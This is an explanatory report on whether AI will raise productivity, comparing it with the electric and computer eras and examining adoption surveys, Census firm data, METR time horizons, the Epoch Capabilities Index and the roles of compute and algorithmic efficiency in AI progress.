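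Information technology added a total of 0.64 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 2004 and 2012. That was far below its contribution in the boom years and slightly below that of 1974 to 1995, so Gordon was right about the slowdown. But it was still more than a third of all labour productivity growth, from a sector that had never produced as much as 7 per cent of business output.

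Byrne and colleagues disagreed with Gordon mainly about the future. They thought official statistics had understated how fast chips were getting cheaper, and they expected labour productivity to grow by about 1.8 per cent a year. If technology improved faster and prompted more innovation elsewhere, they thought growth could reach about 2.5 per cent, above the 2.25 per cent average since 1889. Their least and most favourable assumptions gave growth rates of 0.88 and 2.82 per cent.

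Growth in the 2010s was about 1.5 per cent a year, below their main forecast, and the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors almost stopped improving after 2015. But growth has been faster since 2022, so the slow decade did not prove Gordon right either.

### Can one technology bring two waves?

In *Will History Repeat Itself?*, Syverson (2013) pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed halfway through the electric era, at roughly the same stage as in the computer era, and had then accelerated again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later updated his comparison, lining up the two periods so that 1915 matches 1995.

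| Stage | Electricity and engines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start | 1890–1915 | 1970–1995 |
| First acceleration | 1915–1924 | 1995–2004, at 2.8% a year |
| Slowdown | 1924–1932 | from 2004, at 1.3% a year in 2005–2016 |
| Second acceleration | 1933–1940, at 2.7% a year | due from 2013, if the pattern held |

Productivity growth recovered after a very similar slowdown in the 1920s, so pessimists cannot treat a slowdown after the first boom as proof that a technology is exhausted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the growth from a general-purpose technology can come in several waves. They suggest that AI could bring the next one, whether people call it a new technology or a second wave of computing.

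However, productivity accelerated later than the comparison implied. If the earlier pattern had repeated on schedule, the slow period would have lasted about eight years and ended in 2013, the year Syverson's comment appeared. It lasted about 18 years, until the middle of 2022.

The precedent itself also has problems. The Great Depression began in 1929 and was at its worst around 1933. It probably deepened the slowdown, and some of the 2.7 per cent growth that followed may have been ordinary recovery.

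The electric era also had more than one new technology. Syverson groups electricity and the internal combustion engine as "portable power", while Perez puts electricity and the car in separate revolutions. The second acceleration may therefore owe more to cars, lorries and mass production than to electricity, in which case a single technology did not bring both waves.

Even together, the two technologies may account for only 30 per cent of US productivity growth between 1899 and 1941, according to a study cited by ITIF (2018), an American think tank on technology policy. ITIF thinks this is too low, because the study covered only some of the technologies' uses. But if the true share is anywhere near 30 per cent, a rise or fall in national productivity is weak evidence of whether electricity could produce another wave of growth.

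The precedent shows that a second acceleration is possible, but a single earlier case isn't enough to estimate how likely AI is to cause one, when it would start, or how large it would be.

### Will the gains fade or renew themselves?

AI could have large effects even if it is a late stage of the computer revolution. In Perez's scheme, most people benefit during deployment, which comes late. Gains can also continue after adoption is complete. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the levelling off of electricity's spread to around 1929, four years before productivity accelerated again.

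If AI is like the dynamo rather than the light bulb, it can continue to add to growth after all firms have adopted it, but only while it keeps improving and people keep finding new uses for it.

Baily and colleagues expect the longest-lasting effect from inventions that improve research, but research also gets harder. In the chip industry, the percentage improvement from a given amount of research effort halved about every ten years. At that rate, a tool that doubled every researcher's output would make up for about ten years of decline. After that, growth would slow again unless the tool had also improved.

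Whether AI keeps producing new gains therefore depends less on whether it is a new wave or a later stage of the computer revolution than on how long it keeps improving at a given cost and whether firms and researchers keep inventing things with it. There is already good evidence that AI is improving, but much less evidence that those inventions are raising productivity.

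## What does a society already full of computers give AI?

A society full of computers gives AI text and pictures to learn from, chips to run on, networks that reach people, and a public that already owns the devices needed to use it. With these advantages, generative AI reached about 40 per cent of working-age Americans in less than two years, while the personal computer took about twelve. But most users rely on AI for only a small part of their work, and earlier software had already taken over many of the easiest jobs.

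### Four things AI did not have to wait for

Language models are the clearest example of Perez's point that AI rests on earlier computing. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The text itself shows whether the prediction was right, so developers don't have to pay anyone to label it, but they need an enormous amount of it. The web supplied it, because people had already put encyclopaedias, news, arguments and computer code online for their own reasons. A developer in 1980 would have had to find all this on paper and type it in. Baily and colleagues describe a model built from this text as a computer model of the human discourse on the internet.

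People who play video games paid for much of the early development of GPUs, the chips in graphics cards. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on about 1.2 million labelled photographs that other researchers had gathered from the web. AlexNet was a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, and it did so well that much of the field switched to neural networks.

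Cloud data centres and fast networks gave AI a way to reach users. The largest models don't fit on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so they run in a data centre and exchange text with the user. A question and its answer usually take up less data than a photograph, so an old phone is good enough. Cloud companies were already renting out computers by the hour when ChatGPT appeared, but they soon had to buy far more AI chips to meet demand.

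The users were ready too. In the 1980s a household had to buy an expensive machine to have a computer, and in the 1990s it needed a modem and an internet subscription to get online. ChatGPT is free or cheap and needs no technical skill. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) suggests that this is why AI spread so fast outside work. It may also explain why workers started using AI before their employers adopted it. The paper quotes Aaron Levie, the head of the storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when employees who disliked their office software signed up for web services without asking the IT department.

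Earlier technologies needed more new infrastructure as they spread than AI does. Jovanovic and Rousseau explain that wiring was expensive and that delays in distributing electricity made it costlier to electrify a new factory. Computers may have had a different problem, because their price fell so quickly that buyers could save money by waiting. People who subscribe to an AI service have less reason to wait, because the provider can replace the model without asking them to buy new equipment.

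People need more than a device and a connection to start using AI. In 2025 about 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but only 0.7 per cent of those in low-income countries did.

### AI, the personal computer and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues based their survey questions on those the US government had used since 1984 to ask about computers, so the two sets of answers are fairly comparable. In their St. Louis Fed blog post on the results, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they count each technology's age from the release of its first mass-market version.

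| Technology | Counted from | Early adoption | Time to reach about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after three years | about 12 years |
| Internet | opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | about 20% after two years | about 5 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 39% after 21 months | under 2 years |

They have since revised the 39 per cent figure up to 45. In their latest survey round, in May 2026, 62 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The personal computer had reached 66 per cent after twenty years.

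Generative AI adoption has not grown exponentially, which would have required larger increases each quarter. The figures in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) rise by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter on average, with no clear sign of speeding up or levelling off.

AI's lead was smaller at work. In 1984, 25 per cent of workers used a computer for their job, and the first estimate for generative AI in 2024 was 27 per cent, so Bick and colleagues judged that the two had spread about equally fast. Using revised figures, they put AI ahead in the final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026. The 1984 figure may also overstate how quickly PCs spread, because the survey asked about using "a computer" and so probably counted people at terminals of large shared machines, which offices had before the IBM PC.

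ChatGPT alone had over 300 million weekly users worldwide by December 2024, two years after its launch, according to OpenAI. Visits to it more than doubled over roughly the year to spring 2025, because it had 42 per cent more users and they visited 50 per cent more often.

### What firms tell the Census Bureau

American firms have adopted AI more slowly than American workers. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and has asked them about AI since September 2023. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to the use of AI "in any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

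| Share using AI | Old question | Broader question |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 3.7% (December 2023), 5.4% (February 2024) | 17.3% (November 2025), 24.6% (October 2026) |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | about 12% (September 2025) | about 30% (February 2026), 41% (October 2026) |
| All firms, weighted by employment | 11% (autumn 2025) | 32% (winter 2025–26) |

The recent figures for all firms come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The programmer Simon Willison calculated the figures for large firms as six-survey averages in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). AI use among large firms can hardly have risen from 12 to 30 per cent in five months, so most of that jump must come from the question's new wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) confirms that the new question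 raised the reported rate.

Each question shows growth when taken separately. Under the old one, the share of firms using AI rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* was too hasty in treating a later dip in the employment-weighted rate as evidence that business demand had stalled, because under the broader question the share for all firms rose by about two-fifths in eleven months. That rise was slightly larger than firms had expected. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 20 and 23 per cent of them expected to be using AI within six months.

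The series has another break from 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI.

In May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, about twice the share of firms that reported using any AI. Part of the gap comes from counting every firm equally, since most firms are tiny and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from workers using AI without their managers' knowledge.

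### Many users, little use

These figures measure how many people and firms use AI at all (breadth). The amount of work they do with it (depth) is much lower. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three measures for American workers from the same survey.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
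| Work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours they thought it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

A saving of 2.2 per cent is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. Almost all the growth in this average came from additional users. People who had used AI in the past week saved about 5.7 per cent of their hours in 2024 and 5.6 per cent in 2026, even though AI models improved greatly between those dates. Perhaps newer users have less to gain, which would hide an improvement among the earlier ones. The figures rest on people's own guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken.

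*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the survey, broke jobs down into tasks. Workers were shown the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used it, but no task had an adoption rate above 70 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were above 50 per cent, according to an Equitable Growth column with the same title (2026). People doing the same task therefore often differ in whether they use AI, and their age, education and sex explain little of the difference.

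Experience may explain more. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, and Bick and colleagues think that workers learn it for one purpose and then try it on others. If they are right, workers will use AI for more tasks even if it doesn't improve further. But keen people also start sooner, so the early users might have used it more from the start.

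Company surveys show a similar gap between having AI and relying on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

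AI has also been slow to affect profits. For Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues' *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were extending AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, and that share had not grown. A real gain in one department can be too small to show in a large company's total profit. McKinsey also finds that individual workers benefit from using AI in ways their employers have yet to capture, so a worker who finishes early may not take on more work.

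### How a mature base holds AI back

AI has to improve on tools that are already good. Suppose finding a fact took an hour in a library, then a minute with a search engine, and now takes 20 seconds with AI. The search engine saved 59 minutes, and AI saves another 40 seconds. Similarly, Mint (2026) attributes much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s to retailers, who used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock. A chain that already tracks every item can't make that gain again. Baily and colleagues note that productivity growth was modest even though firms had mature machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones, and they think this should temper hopes of another boom.

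This objection is strong for search but weaker for writing and programming. Word processors let people correct and copy text, but people still had to compose it. In August 2024, 57 per cent of people who used generative AI at work used it to write messages, 49 per cent to look things up and 42 per cent to write code. Much of what they used it for was therefore work that earlier software had left to them.

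Old software and routines are a more persistent obstacle. Anyone with a browser can paste a letter into a chat window, but an AI agent that handles insurance claims needs access to customer records, which may sit in several systems that were never meant to work together. The insurer also has to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Rules about sensitive data slow adoption further. One common prediction, based on job tasks, was that 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use in younger firms, which fits the idea that old systems get in the way, though younger firms may also be in different lines of business.

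The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's small-business programme, in which 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. This is an especially wide gap between trying AI and rebuilding a business around it. These owners had all chosen to take a business course, so they are hardly typical, but even they had mostly added AI to the way they already worked, much as factory owners used their first electric motor to turn the old shaft.

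The computers people already have help AI least with manual work. In the task survey, nobody reported using generative AI to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients. Farming, transport and construction have the lowest AI adoption in the Census data, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. AI can do these tasks through robots and driverless vehicles, but someone has to build, buy and maintain each machine. Most of these machines are not yet in place, just as most people did not yet have a computer in 1981.

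Even so, jobs that look manual often include some work that AI can do. About 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly double the commonly predicted rate, and so do 76 per cent of people who repair computers and office machines. Workers in both jobs also have to plan, look things up and deal with customers.

### A faster start or a higher ceiling?

The evidence for a faster start is good. Measured from launch, generative AI reached 40 per cent of adults about ten years sooner than the personal computer did. The low cost of trying it is a convincing explanation, although Bick and colleagues did not test that explanation against others. A faster start brings the gains forward but does not make them larger.

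Existing computers increase AI's potential benefit in one way. Far more work is now done on screens than in 1981, when most letters and invoices were on paper, so software alone can reach much more of it. The actual benefit depends on what AI does with that work, and so far the time saved per user has not grown.

Wider adoption of AI can save only a limited amount of time. If every American worker saved as much time as the people who now use AI each week, the total saving would rise from 2.2 to about 5.6 per cent of work hours. Even that estimate is probably too high, because many of those who don't use AI do manual work. There may also be few new adopters among firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of executives in seven countries, only 4 per cent of firms on balance expected to start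 using any AI in the next three years. Larger savings would have to come from better models, reorganised work or machines that can do physical jobs, none of which existing computers provide by themselves.

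## What has made AI improve exponentially so far?

AI has improved mainly because developers have trained leading models with four to five times as much computation each year as the year before, and have found methods that get more from each calculation. By a simple estimate, the added computation explains slightly more than half of the recent improvement, and better methods explain the rest. The split is uncertain because some of the best methods help only in very large models. Whether the improvement is exponential depends on the measure. The length of the tasks AI can finish has grown exponentially, while the broadest index of AI ability has risen in a straight line.

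### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test can't track progress for long, because its scores barely differ among early models, which get almost everything wrong, or among later ones, which get almost everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale, which Epoch AI now publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

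They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They then assumed that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks.

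On the original scale, GPT-4 from 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 from 2025 has 2.65. WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by definition, so the formula predicts scores of 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 4 per cent and GPT-5 would score 50 per cent. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the harder one.

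The zero on this index is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to say that one model is 10 per cent more capable than another. Steady progress appears as a straight line, and becomes exponential only when scores are converted into something like METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's score on the index, predicts its time horizon in minutes fairly well, giving about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Each equal step up the index therefore multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

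A single number also doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. The number doesn't measure speed or price either. The benchmarks behind it lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and some contain errors. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

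### How fast the index has risen

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year over the whole period they studied, with a likely range of 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the trend to change once, the rate was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. By their formula, the time horizon doubled every 6.4 months before the change and every 3.3 months after it.

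They were careful about this speed-up because their method reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time in simulated data that had none. But the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI later estimated the rise since 2024 at 14 to 15 ECI points a year.

Reasoning models kept up the faster pace of progress but may not have started it. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the estimated turning point came several months before the first one was released. That date may well be wrong, because there are so few record-setting models to estimate it from.

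OpenAI's internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a November 2026 reading reported by the Russian news site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024.

METR found a much larger change at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause this, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. But it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR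 considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes the acceleration very seriously but concedes that the public models alone could show one jump and otherwise unchanged progress. With OpenAI at 17 per cent and Anthropic at 90, it is too early to say that the whole field has sped up again.

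### METR's time horizon and the tasks that ran out

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time, t, gets longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which success and failure are equally likely. If α is 6 and β is 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model would then succeed at two-hour tasks about 29 per cent of the time and at tasks of about 24 minutes 80 per cent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports both the 50 and the 80 per cent horizons.

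*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and first estimated its doubling time, at seven months. Later estimates are shorter.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024, tentatively | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates holds. Over two years, tasks become 11 times longer at the slowest rate and about 100 times longer at the fastest.

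The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, it fails too few to show where its limit is. METR usually leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its fits, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same in its own projections. The original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

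On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives new results on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it agrees with the older data. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. An increase from 110 minutes to 40 hours by September 2026 is about four and a half doublings, at a little under four months each.

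The shorter tasks have problems too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They also note that experts supplied 29 per cent of the task times because METR had too few valid human attempts.

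This easy stretch may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, since GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes in 2023 and o3 had passed 30 minutes by April 2025. It can't explain the growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian themselves don't dispute that the trend is exponential.

### Longer tasks, but which tasks?

All of METR's original tasks involved software or research, and a computer could check the results. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which lets a model try repeatedly and rewards its successes. This works less well when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

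METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The best evidence is from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

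Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two results gives a 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's real tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on only two points. The October horizon was about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, so Naam is right that there is a large gap. But the horizon on OpenAI's tasks was still doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

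Naam's criticism is strongest for reliable performance. He says OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew dramatically more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data predicted. The same rough curves support this, rising only from 13 to 16 minutes, though those times are far shorter than the tasks they are based on. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the gain.

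### More chips, better chips and longer training

The amount of computation used to train a model depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long the training lasts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected the available estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Suleyman's figures imply growth of over sixfold a year, but he compared a model from 2010 with the largest ones of 2025.

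More and faster chips explain much of this, since BOND's figures show leading AI supercomputers growing about 2.5-fold a year. To reach four- or fivefold, developers needed a further increase of 1.6 to 2 times a year, which most likely came from longer training runs and keeping the chips busier. This division is rough because the two sets of data cover different years and machines. Training runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. If a three-month run grew 1.6-fold each year, after five years it would take more than two and a half years.

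Companies have published little since 2024 about how much computation they use for training, so the total computing power of the world's AI chips is a better guide to recent growth. It has risen about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If chips deliver 49 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, spending must have grown about 2.2-fold a year to account for the rest.

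Only a small part of that computing power trains the models that people use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments and other training. A company can therefore increase the size of its largest training run faster than its stock of chips for a few years by giving that run a bigger share of its compute.

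### Better algorithms and better data

Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers can get the same result with a third of the training compute. Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency improves.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates total progress from the gains of individual inventions and finds a lower rate. Higher estimates usually include gains from work done after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason.

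| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| A 2025 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages | 3.5-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | All stages, from benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
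| A 2026 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages | 10-fold | not given |

The range of 1 to 50 is wide because of how Ho and colleagues made their estimate. They compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained the models in each generation with the same methods and data, so the comparison isolates the effect of extra compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models in general also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute could explain. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (exp(0.297 / 0.168)).

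Small changes in 0.168 greatly change the answer. Using only one generation of Llama gives fourfold a year, while using only another gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the higher figure but could not find a reason to exclude it.

A simpler measure is the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is close to the lower estimates, but it reflects only gains in predicting text.

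It is hard to estimate a separate growth rate for better data because most studies count it as part of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of this progress comes from data. Some of it comes from filtering bad text out of the training material, which they think gives a one-time boost. They expect more from the tasks and examples that companies create for later stages of training, since companies can keep making them. Tests of web datasets suggest a moderate effect. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although one newer dataset's creators claim a tenfold gain.

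### Adding up the sources

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute raises the ECI by about 4.5 points and multiplying it by ten raises the ECI by about 15 (6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the ECI depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

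This makes it possible to predict how fast the index should rise. None of the studies makes the following calculation, which simply combines their numbers:

points per year = 6.5 × (ln a + ln t)

Here a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and t is the yearly growth in training compute. If efficiency triples and compute grows 3.3-fold, the result is 6.5 × (1.10 + 1.19), or 14.9 points.

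| Yearly gain in efficiency | Points from algorithms alone | With compute growing 3.3-fold | With compute growing 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.8 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 14.9 | 16.9 |
| 6-fold | 11.6 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| 10-fold | 15.0 | 22.7 | 24.7 |

The measured rise is 14 to 16 points a year, which fits a threefold gain in efficiency well, while a tenfold gain seems far too high. With a threefold gain, better algorithms would supply about 7 points a year even if compute stopped growing. Chip sales have lately grown about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the existing stock. If training compute slowed to that rate, the predicted rise would fall to about 13 points a year.

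The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate of algorithmic progress is partly derived from the result it is used to explain. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added and attribute the rest to algorithms. Adding the two contributions together is then bound to roughly reproduce the total improvement.

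The 6.5-point figure has a similar problem, because it comes from comparing models whose developers used different methods. Newer models generally have both more compute and better algorithms, so the figure probably includes some gains that came from better algorithms. Comparing the Llama models avoids this problem and suggests a much lower figure of 0.168 of Ho and colleagues' units, or about 3.5 ECI points. This conversion uses the progress of the best models since 2024, which have gained about 0.69 units, or 14 to 15 points, a year, making one unit worth a little over 20 points.

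If we use 3.5 points instead of 6.5, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in compute predict about 13 points a year, which fits nearly as well as the threefold gain did. We can't tell from the index which combination is right. In both cases, algorithms alone contribute about 7 or 8 points a year, so that part of the result is more reliable than either efficiency estimate.

The sources of progress also reinforce one another. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so algorithms might have improved more slowly if compute had not grown. Better models attract customers and investors, who pay for more chips. AI now also helps with the research.

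### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason why compute and algorithms are hard to separate. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements mattered little. Together, including the transformer design itself, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even allowing for changes they did not test, the total stayed below 100 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

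They think scale explains most of this gap. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older language models that transformers replaced, in a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with model size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023. They estimate that the switch to transformers had by then made training 352 times more efficient. Developers also learned that they had been using too little text, and dividing compute better between larger models and more text added a further factor of 3.7. All other changes combined added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured in logarithms.

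The choice of baseline can make algorithmic efficiency appear to grow without any new ideas. Suppose a developer keeps one modern transformer design and trains larger models every year. The developer's algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. It stays constant, at twice the baseline's efficiency, when measured against a plain transformer.

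The estimate of 7 or 8 points a year from algorithms alone may therefore be too high, because some of those gains could stop if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals compute times the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency further has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

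They also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Compute was growing fast, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, and might find them. We can't test this with past data, because compute has been growing the whole time.

The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so applying the results to 2023 means extending the trend to many thousands of times more compute. The main conclusion held when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the estimated difference in scaling by a quarter. But few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might shrink the transformer's advantage. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

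### Cheaper old abilities and more expensive new ones

Better hardware helped nearly everyone because anybody could buy the new chips. But how much cheaper AI has become depends on what someone is paying for.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A lower price per token does not always make an answer cheaper, because reasoning models write long passages of working before they reply and so use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made them substantially more expensive to run.

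The price of a completed task is a more useful measure than the price per token, and it can fall while the price per token stays the same. If an agent succeeds 23 per cent of the time, a user pays for an average of 4.3 attempts per success, compared with 2.2 if it succeeds 46 per cent of the time. OpenAI's improvement on two-to-four-hour research tasks would therefore have halved the cost of a success between March and October 2026, if each attempt had cost the same. Someone also has to spend time identifying which attempts failed.

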